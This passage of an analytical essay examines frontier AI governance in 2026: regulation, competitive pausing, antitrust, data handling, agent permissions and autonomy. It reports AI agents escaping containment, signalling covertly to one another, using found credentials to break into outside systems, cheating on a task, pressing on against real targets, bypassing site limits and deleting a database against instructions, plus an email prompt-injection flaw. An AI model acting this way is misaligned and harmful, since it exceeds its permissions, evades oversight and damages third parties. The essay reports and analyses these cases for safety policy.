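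Regulators also have few experts. New York's governor announced the state AI office's first full-time hire in September 2026, little more than three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. The state plans to charge large developers for running the office, which should help it grow without depending on one company's goodwill. The state's attorney general also announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

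Governments can build expertise, though. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers unpublished versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways around them, including some that worked on almost any request, and the companies used the results to strengthen their defences. Finding a flaw is easier than deciding whether a whole company should stop, but an office with testers this skilled could at least challenge a company's evidence.

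Supporters of licensing usually give too little weight to the danger of concentrated state power. The Sanders–Casar bill would let one official decide which AI counts as advanced and give that official complete access to developers' systems. These powers could help an honest official find hidden risks, but a dishonest one could use them to favour friendly companies, punish critics or seek to use the models for surveillance. California's and New York's laws both exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so neither does much about misuse by the federal government. Narrow powers would be safer. A stop order could expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed it, and the official could be required to publish the reasons for it, except for details that would help an attacker.

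Asking Congress for a single national rule also carries a political risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The draft would require audits of four frontier developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audits would add a requirement that California and New York lack. But if Congress suspended the state laws and the federal law went unenforced, developers would face fewer limits than before.

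Developers might also move to escape strict rules. Moving does little for a company that wants customers in the EU, because the AI Act applies to models sold there wherever the developer is based. It works better for a company that uses its strongest model only internally. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a developer could train and use one in another state without filing anything in New York. A federal law would remove that option within the United States. To deal with moves abroad, Sanders and Casar want the government to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, but their proposed pause on American developers wouldn't depend on other countries agreeing.

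## Which systems to build or hold back when rivals carry on

Sanders and Casar would make American developers pause even if developers in other countries carried on. A company acting alone faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because its competitors can keep selling their systems while it holds back a profitable one. Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would slow down much by itself, and the case for a law is weaker if he is wrong. If he is right, companies will tend to break their promises whenever a rival is close behind, and outside evaluators will mostly be limited to reporting it.

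### What a company can hold back

A company can hold back long before it has anything to sell. If researchers find a method that makes models more capable but harder to oversee, the company has to decide whether to pursue it. It also has to decide how to divide up its computing power. Monitoring Astra, for example, took up computing power that OpenAI could have used for training. The company then has to decide whether to start a large training run, which Anthropic put off in November. Once a model exists, the company can release it to everyone, release it only to approved customers or with some abilities blocked, or keep it in-house.

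A company loses less by holding back early, since it hasn't yet spent the money and no customers are waiting. But while rivals notice at once when a competitor launches a model, a training run that never started looks to them much like one going on in secret. A company that holds back early therefore can't easily prove it, or tell whether anyone else has done the same.

### Delays, restricted releases and their cost

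Some of the best evidence that a safety body has delayed a frontier model is the testimony of Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, in the trial of *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit, Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that the committee's questions before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

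This shows that the committee does more than read reports. But the quoted testimony omits the names of the models and the dates, reasons and length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI lost any business. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to be worth contesting.

The committee has more power than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives it. When OpenAI restructured that October, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained terms that let the committee require safeguards or halt a release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Under that rule, losing sales to a rival is no reason to launch, but a director who thinks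 OpenAI is more careful than its rivals could still argue that staying ahead serves the mission. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had its own staff.

Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models more openly. In April 2026, it revealed that the unreleased Claude Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades in widely used software, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic still limits who may use the Mythos line. In November, it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

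This arrangement loses Anthropic some revenue, because some customers would pay for the abilities that Fable blocks. But the company still earns money from the same model, so it gives up much less than it would by not releasing the model at all. OpenAI's plan to give only a few testers Astra's advanced hacking abilities has the same advantage.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious. Readers can't use a company's list of its own sacrifices to tell these cases apart, because the list leaves out the sacrifices the company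 declined to make.

Clear cases in which executives overruled a safety objection are also hard to find. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o comes close, but the testers who thought the model seemed slightly off had not formally recommended stopping it. A different kind of failure preceded the July 2026 break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to one of the company's hacking tests but advised that stopping it "was not required", so no executive had to overrule them. Competition could cause failures like this by making staff slower to object, though nothing published shows that it did here.

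### Why waiting alone can lose

In this invented example, two rival companies, Tarn and Birk, each have a new agent ready. Each can launch now or spend six months improving its safeguards first. If they launch at the same time, whether now or later, each makes $60 million. If only one launches now, it makes $90 million and the other makes $20 million.

Each hurried launch also has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. An accident would cost each company $200 million, because customers would lose trust in both. Each hurried launch therefore costs each company $20 million on average. The table shows what they can expect to make, in millions of dollars.

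| | Birk waits | Birk launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **Tarn waits** | Tarn 60, Birk 60 | Tarn 0, Birk 70 |
| **Tarn launches now** | Tarn 70, Birk 0 | Tarn 20, Birk 20 |

Tarn does better by launching now, whether Birk launches or waits. It makes 70 instead of 60 if Birk waits, and 20 instead of nothing if Birk launches. Birk is in the same position, so both launch and make 20 each, although each would have made 60 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applies the term to the frontier developers.

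Now suppose the companies agree to wait, and each lets in an evaluator who can see its launch plans. If the evaluator catches Tarn preparing to launch early, Birk launches at the same time, and Tarn makes 20 instead of 70. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, Tarn can expect to make 70 − 50*p* by cheating. Once *p* is above one-fifth, that is less than the 60 it makes by waiting. So the evaluator can miss most attempts at cheating and the agreement still works without any fine, as long as the warnings come early enough for Birk to respond.

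Some trust is still necessary, because launching now remains Tarn's best choice if it is sure that Birk will cheat. A third company that never signed could also take customers from both, which is why American developers worry so much about China.

Tarn might even wait without an agreement if an accident cost the company at fault $600 million instead of $200 million. If Birk waited, Tarn would then make only 30 by launching now, compared with 60 by waiting. If Birk launched, Tarn would lose 20 by launching too and break even by waiting. This may help explain why OpenAI held back much of its work on Astra in August, only weeks after its agents had broken into another company. A second accident would probably have been very expensive. But the table includes only losses to the two companies. Harm to anyone else affects the choice only if courts, regulators or customers make the company pay for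 it.

Well before 2026, *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers pause together when tests found dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that leading developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. That agreement doesn't settle what an executive should do when a competitor has found the same abilities and carried on.

### Clauses about competitors

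Without an agreement, companies have written policies that take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

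That last condition is valuable because if two companies both had it, neither could have weaker safeguards than the other, so they couldn't keep lowering them in response to each other. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are still stronger than a rival's, and it may know little about the rival's.

Anthropic went further when it dropped its commitment to pause. It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Under its policy, Anthropic still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead or when all its close competitors are demonstrably careful.

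Anthropic's third promise is to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard a competitor adopts, if it could do so at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime, so this clause is more likely to spread cheap improvements than expensive ones.

Anthropic must also explain itself when it cites rivals as a reason to go ahead. If it thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and defends a decision partly by saying its own models add little to that risk, its risk report must describe what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits Anthropic expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. This makes it harder to use competition as a casual excuse, but readers will still struggle to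 check the comparison because much of it concerns models that other companies haven't released.

A much older clause in OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, works in the opposite direction. It commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other project that shares its values, cares about safety and is close to building artificial general intelligence first. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to keep publishing the Charter, but Not For Private Gain says the company has given little indication of how it now regards this commitment. OpenAI could avoid acting on the promise indefinitely by finding fault with every rival's values.

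### The 2026 call to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. On 28 July, employees of several AI companies released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By the next day, the statement had 1,224 signatures and the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

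The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone, which is roughly Tarn's position in the table. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, so it was not simply a protest by worried staff. The companies also had a lot to lose from a slowdown, since Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Within days, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same week, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported.

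In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) then called for slower progress, giving two reasons. AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and in the July break-in, many agents had worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

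He also said he had rejected a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from studying them for longer. He now thinks one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. By pacing, he means continuing to train models while taking enough time to make them safe and having outsiders confirm that they are.

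Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. An embedded evaluator is a relatively small burden on a company and makes a later agreement easier to check. Slower progress would be a much larger burden, and Amodei largely left it to the two later steps, which need others to join.

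Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. This is a good reason to distrust limits that the leading companies negotiate privately, but a weaker reason to distrust limits set by a legislature.

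### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, and that this reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

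*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue from this sequence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

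The complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. It may be weakest in showing that there was an agreement, since praising a rival's essay is much less than promising to delay a particular model. Each company can also lawfully decide on its own to slow down. But the suit attacks deals like Tarn and Birk's agreement to wait, because their customers would go without a better product for six months. The threat of triple damages therefore makes it riskier for companies to discuss the timing of their models, even where an agreement would make everyone safer.

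The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose the exemption, which they call a ruse, and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Talks limited to safety methods, such as how to contain agents, would probably do little harm to competition, but they wouldn't solve Tarn's problem of when to launch.

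A law imposing the same limits on everyone would make a private deal unnecessary. In November, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include a "speed limit" to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

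On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. They still want companies to compete, partly because they think competition prevents a concentration of power, but within common limits. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, quotes the post's two principles. One is to set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and the other is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

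OpenAI wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Perplexity is precise and takes few resources to compute, but companies could compare scores only if they tested their models on the same text and none of the models had already seen it. Training by trial and error can also make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would therefore also use other tests.

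The first safety check would assess how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, notes that OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence that would pass the check. It adds that an agreement would be clearer if it named who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Tarn and Birk would need to settle both points before either could safely wait.

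Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the text so far, because a movable limit with no number doesn't stop anyone. But OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and says its own training pause hurt it competitively. If OpenAI is sincere, it has a good reason to help set the numbers.

### Evidence that would settle the point

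The most useful evidence would come from a company that kept waiting after a rival had launched something better. Anthropic may soon provide some, because its postponed training run is due to begin in January. If a competitor releases a much stronger model before then, Karnofsky's prediction will look stronger if Anthropic brings the training forward, and weaker if it keeps to its schedule or extends the delay because its security isn't ready.

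Kolter's two delays may be partial evidence of whether OpenAI holds back models while rivals sell theirs. OpenAI could publish which models were delayed, for how long, and what competitors were selling at the time. A three-month delay to a finished model while a rival sold a similar one would be strong evidence of restraint, but a week's delay would show very little if the model had no competition. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to cover the committee's use of its powers in the first report.

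Evidence could also come from the competitor clauses. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because a rival had weaker ones, its framework would require it to say so publicly.

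## What data and tools a system may reach

Tarn decided separately to train its agent on staff chat and to let customers connect their own chat. It could cut the customers' connections in minutes, but undoing the training would have been much harder. The training had already changed the model's weights, and the only sure way to remove what a model has learned is to retrain it without the data.

### Training on customers' conversations

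AI companies generally promise businesses more data protection than individuals. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they don't train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns this off. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train on their new chats, with the setting on by default. It said it would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed and for 30 days otherwise.

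Deleting conversations quickly limits what a thief or a curious employee can read. But staff who investigate misuse may need older records to see a pattern. By April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. Courts can override a company's retention rules. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted until September.

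Inside the company, the main protection is to limit who can open the records. Anthropic's 2024 security plan called for several levels of clearance, with permissions based on an employee's role. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a security drive begun in April 2026, Anthropic also cut the number of staff and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to customer data.

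A company can accidentally break its own promises about training data if its software is misconfigured. Anthropic tries not to train on its models' private reasoning, because doing so might teach them to hide it, but it found that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its training runs to do this. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. Nothing public suggests that customers' data entered training in the same way, but the accident is a good reason for outsiders to want to inspect the software as well as read the terms.

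### Disputes over unpublished research

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, said he asked OpenAI employees whether the model had seen those sessions, and they told him it did not look up user data. He said he asked again about training and got no answer.

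OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later realised was about the pair, and finished checking its proof on 6 September. It then offered them a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It adds that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products played a role, though it thinks this unlikely. *Live Science* reported in September that OpenAI also ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months.

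Removing names protects people's privacy but does little to keep a mathematician's ideas secret. OpenAI's denial is therefore firmer on whether anyone looked up the drafts than on whether older sessions reached the training data. The rumour could also explain part of the coincidence, because hearing that somebody may have solved a problem gives others a good reason to try it.

Anthropic faced a similar complaint that month. It had announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had a larger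 role in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to a *New York Times* investigation that The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). This answer is more complete than OpenAI's because it addresses both ways the work could have leaked.

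Neither complainant has shown that a company took anything, and scientists often reach the same result independently. But only the companies can search their training data and access logs, so a researcher can't prove it either way. An outside evaluator could run that search without publishing anyone's drafts. The question will probably come up again because the labs may now be competing with their own customers, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out.

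### Filtering dangerous material

Developers can also leave hazardous text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without hurting their performance on unrelated tasks. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material.

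However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the input. A company that filters its training data and then connects the model to a search engine may restore the model's access to some of the information it removed.

### Giving an agent only what it needs

In running systems, security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. An agent should therefore have its own account, separate from that of the person who started it. If it uses an employee's account, it can reach whatever the employee can, and the logs may not show whether the agent or the employee took a given action.

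One of OpenAI's internal models noticed that something it needed was missing and explored other machines under its owner's name without a good reason. It also tried machines belonging to other employees, but couldn't get in. OpenAI judged the incident low-severity. If the model's account had covered only the machine it was working on, it presumably couldn't have gotten into any others.

The credentials an agent uses, such as passwords and digital keys, should expire soon after the task ends, so that leaked ones quickly become useless. In 2024, Anthropic planned to give employees only temporary access to model weights, and only after they justified the request and a colleague approved it. It now also asks external testers to keep the keys to its models outside the environment where the agent runs, so that the agent can't copy the keys.

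Permission to read is separate from permission to write, which covers changing, deleting or sending something. The distinction is clear for a database but less so for the web, where an agent that only needs to read pages can often fill in forms too. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). A company that wants to rule this out has to cut the live connection or put a filter in front of it.

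### One repair under two sets of permissions

Suppose a chain of dental clinics uses Tarn's agent to fix a mistake in its invoicing program. The agent could do the job with either of these sets of permissions.

| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The programmer's own | One made for this task |
| What it can read | All the company's code, staff chat and 200,000 patients' records | The invoicing code and invented test records |
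| What it can change | Anything the programmer can, including the live database | A separate copy of the invoicing code |
| What it can contact | The whole internet | A store of approved software packages |
| How long its credentials last | 90 days | 8 hours |
| Likely worst result of a mistake | The agent leaks or deletes the patients' records | The agent ruins the copy, and somebody starts again |

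Suppose the clinics run 2,000 tasks a year and one task in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, so they can expect two serious mistakes a year. Suppose also that, under broad permissions, one serious mistake in 20 exposes the patients' records and costs the company $1 million. The expected loss is 2 × 1/20 × $1 million, or $100,000 a year.

Narrow permissions reduce that loss almost to zero, but the agent gets stuck on 5% of its tasks, or 100 a year, because it can't reach something it needs. If a programmer spends an hour and a half on each one, at $100 an hour, that time costs $15,000 a year. Setting up the accounts costs a one-time $40,000. The clinics save a net $45,000 in the first year and $85,000 in each later year.

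If bad mistakes were ten times rarer, the expected loss under broad permissions would be only $10,000 a year, and the clinics would save money by keeping them. Patients might still object, since the $1 million covers only what the company pays.

### When agents find their own credentials

The calculation assumes that the narrow permissions can't be bypassed. The software package store is the weakest part of the design, and a similar service failed at OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's test agents had no internet access but could reach an internal package service that did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online through this service and used it to leave one another messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but the agents soon did both again.

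The agents then found 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access that users had left exposed online. They used these during the July break-in and, once inside, collected many more credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. If the 14 credentials had expired after a day, most would probably have been useless, but OpenAI had no control over when they expired.

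Kenneth DeGraff, a researcher, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's agents had also searched the web for exposed keys and used them to take data from an FBI crime-statistics site. OpenAI confirmed that agents had done something similar to reach data from the Census Bureau, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In June, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Another model published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a site for sharing code, while trying to cheat on a mathematics task.

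The known harm from these cases is small, mainly because the American data was meant for the public, which was more luck than design. An agent that uses any key it finds will eventually find one that gives access to private data.

Anthropic's worst cases happened because Claude had an open internet connection during tests. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems and sent back a security company's credentials.

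The instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the machines online. Anthropic at first considered the intrusions closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it gave more weight to Claude's recklessness, and one of the models had carried on after recognising that its target was real. Whichever mattered more, a working block on internet access would have prevented all three intrusions.

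The test machines also had no access to Anthropic's customer data or sensitive internal systems. This use of least privilege protected Anthropic but left third parties exposed. A company will miss this kind of harm if it considers only which of its own secrets an agent can reach.

Outside testers made similar mistakes with other developers' models. Irregular also left internet access on by accident while testing an OpenAI model. In another test that OpenAI disclosed at the same time, AISI had turned internet access on deliberately. Meta reported in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system after an independent tester made a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Rep. Lieu's website.

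### Companies that use other firms' models

Ordinary businesses have had trouble with permissions too. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which builds on models from companies such as Anthropic, deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,000 executives, and the customer eventually recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating the databases its agent uses in development from those that hold live data. This separation applies the principle of least privilege and would protect live data even if the model kept ignoring instructions.

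In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that uses OpenAI's models. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions that got Copilot to pass on private information from the employee's files. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had suffered from it. Limiting Copilot's access to either outside email or private files would have removed much of what customers were paying for.

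Replit could separate the databases without making its agent much less useful. Companies should make changes like that first. Microsoft's problem is harder, because its product depended on the dangerous combination of permissions.

### Moving research offline

After the July break-in, OpenAI first paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It then decided case by case when work could resume. Under its new rules, breaking into one task or supporting service must not, by itself, open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable services that many tasks had shared, and reduced standing privileges.

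Despite these changes, another model got online through a misconfigured server on 20 September. That escape did much less damage than July's because the model used the connection to consult an outside chatbot. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days and then removed live internet access from all frontier training. The models now search a stored copy of the web.

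OpenAI tested the new arrangement by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Some escaped the small virtual machines meant to contain them, and others found hidden ways to signal between machines. OpenAI sent fixes for the flaws to several open-source projects and began monitoring for such signals. It said the models had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about. Complete isolation isn't possible yet, because staff need some outside connections to run and watch the tests.

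Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. For its wider security work, which had started in April, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Among other changes, its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and internal services must verify one another's identity.

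Isolation seems worth its drawbacks for frontier research, where one mistake can affect an outside company and a stored copy of the web is enough for much of the training. But a stored copy makes tests less realistic, so a model may behave differently when it later uses the live web. Isolation is much less practical when employees use a model for their own work, because an assistant without access to the internet or the company's code and messages couldn't do much of that work.

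### What has changed practice most

Company policy has changed agents' permissions more than outside testing or law have, but mostly in response to accidents. OpenAI's main restrictions followed the July and September escapes and the warning signs about Astra. Anthropic started in April, before any of these incidents became public, because it expected its Mythos models to attract well-resourced attackers. It deserves some credit for starting early, but it admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

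Outsiders have contributed mostly by investigating. DeGraff traced some of OpenAI's agents on the web. Anthropic says METR agreed to investigate the company's incidents with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with METR. Because of mistakes by testing partners, Anthropic also now asks partners that test its models with reduced safeguards against hacking to work without internet access by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation.

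Law has influenced how companies handle customers' data more than what their agents may access. Courts and privacy regulators can order a company to keep or delete customer records. A competitor's disclosure affected agents' access more quickly. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records, and by that evening it had stopped all its hacking tests.

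## How much a system may do without a person's approval

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but a company must also decide how much the agent may do before a person checks its work. The dental clinics' agent, confined to the invoicing code and some invented records, could ask a programmer before every edit or work all night and present a finished repair. Its permissions are the same either way, but if it works all night, nobody sees a mistake until morning.

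### Four settings

A company sets at least four separate limits on an agent's autonomy. It decides how long the agent may work before reporting back. It lists the actions that need approval, such as deleting files, spending money or sending anything outside the company. It decides whether the agent may start other agents, and how many. It also decides which choices the agent may make on its own, from how to fix a bug to whether to release the fix to customers.

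A company can be strict about one setting and loose about another. Tarn, for instance, required a person to approve every change to its product but didn't limit how many changes the agent could propose. It soon dropped the approval rule because of the volume of proposals.

Letting a system start other agents increases the scale of its work more than any other permission. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text those agents generated, so nobody could have approved each step. OpenAI could still trust the answer because a computer had checked the proof, but that check didn't show what the agents did while producing it.

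### A scale for automated research

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research and development from a company's staff to its AI agents. They measure part of it on a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after an American database that breaks about 1,000 jobs down into tasks, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current AI automates each one.

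| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the choices and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves the result |
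| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for approval. At level 3, a person makes choices throughout the task, while at level 4 they mainly judge the finished result and may not know which alternatives the agent rejected.

The scale describes how people and AI divide the work in practice, which can differ from what the company's rules allow. Epoch AI also calls its ratings "quite subjective".

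### What the 26% measures

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for frontier developers to report, including how much of AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic found that in August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, so the whole 26% is at level 4. The share Claude led was under 1% in February according to Pistillo and colleagues, or 1% in March according to Soni (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, so the rise took about half a year.

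IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 items, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

Claude graded Claude on a scale that its creators consider subjective. The grades could be too high or too low, and an outside evaluator could check them by having experienced researchers grade a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

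The steep rise is also easy to misread, because the share of work that Claude leads could double without Claude becoming twice as capable. If Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and led 26%, then at least 64% was at level 3, one level below the work Claude led. A modest improvement in the models, or a small change in how staff use them, could move much of that work to level 4 at once.

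### Doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions

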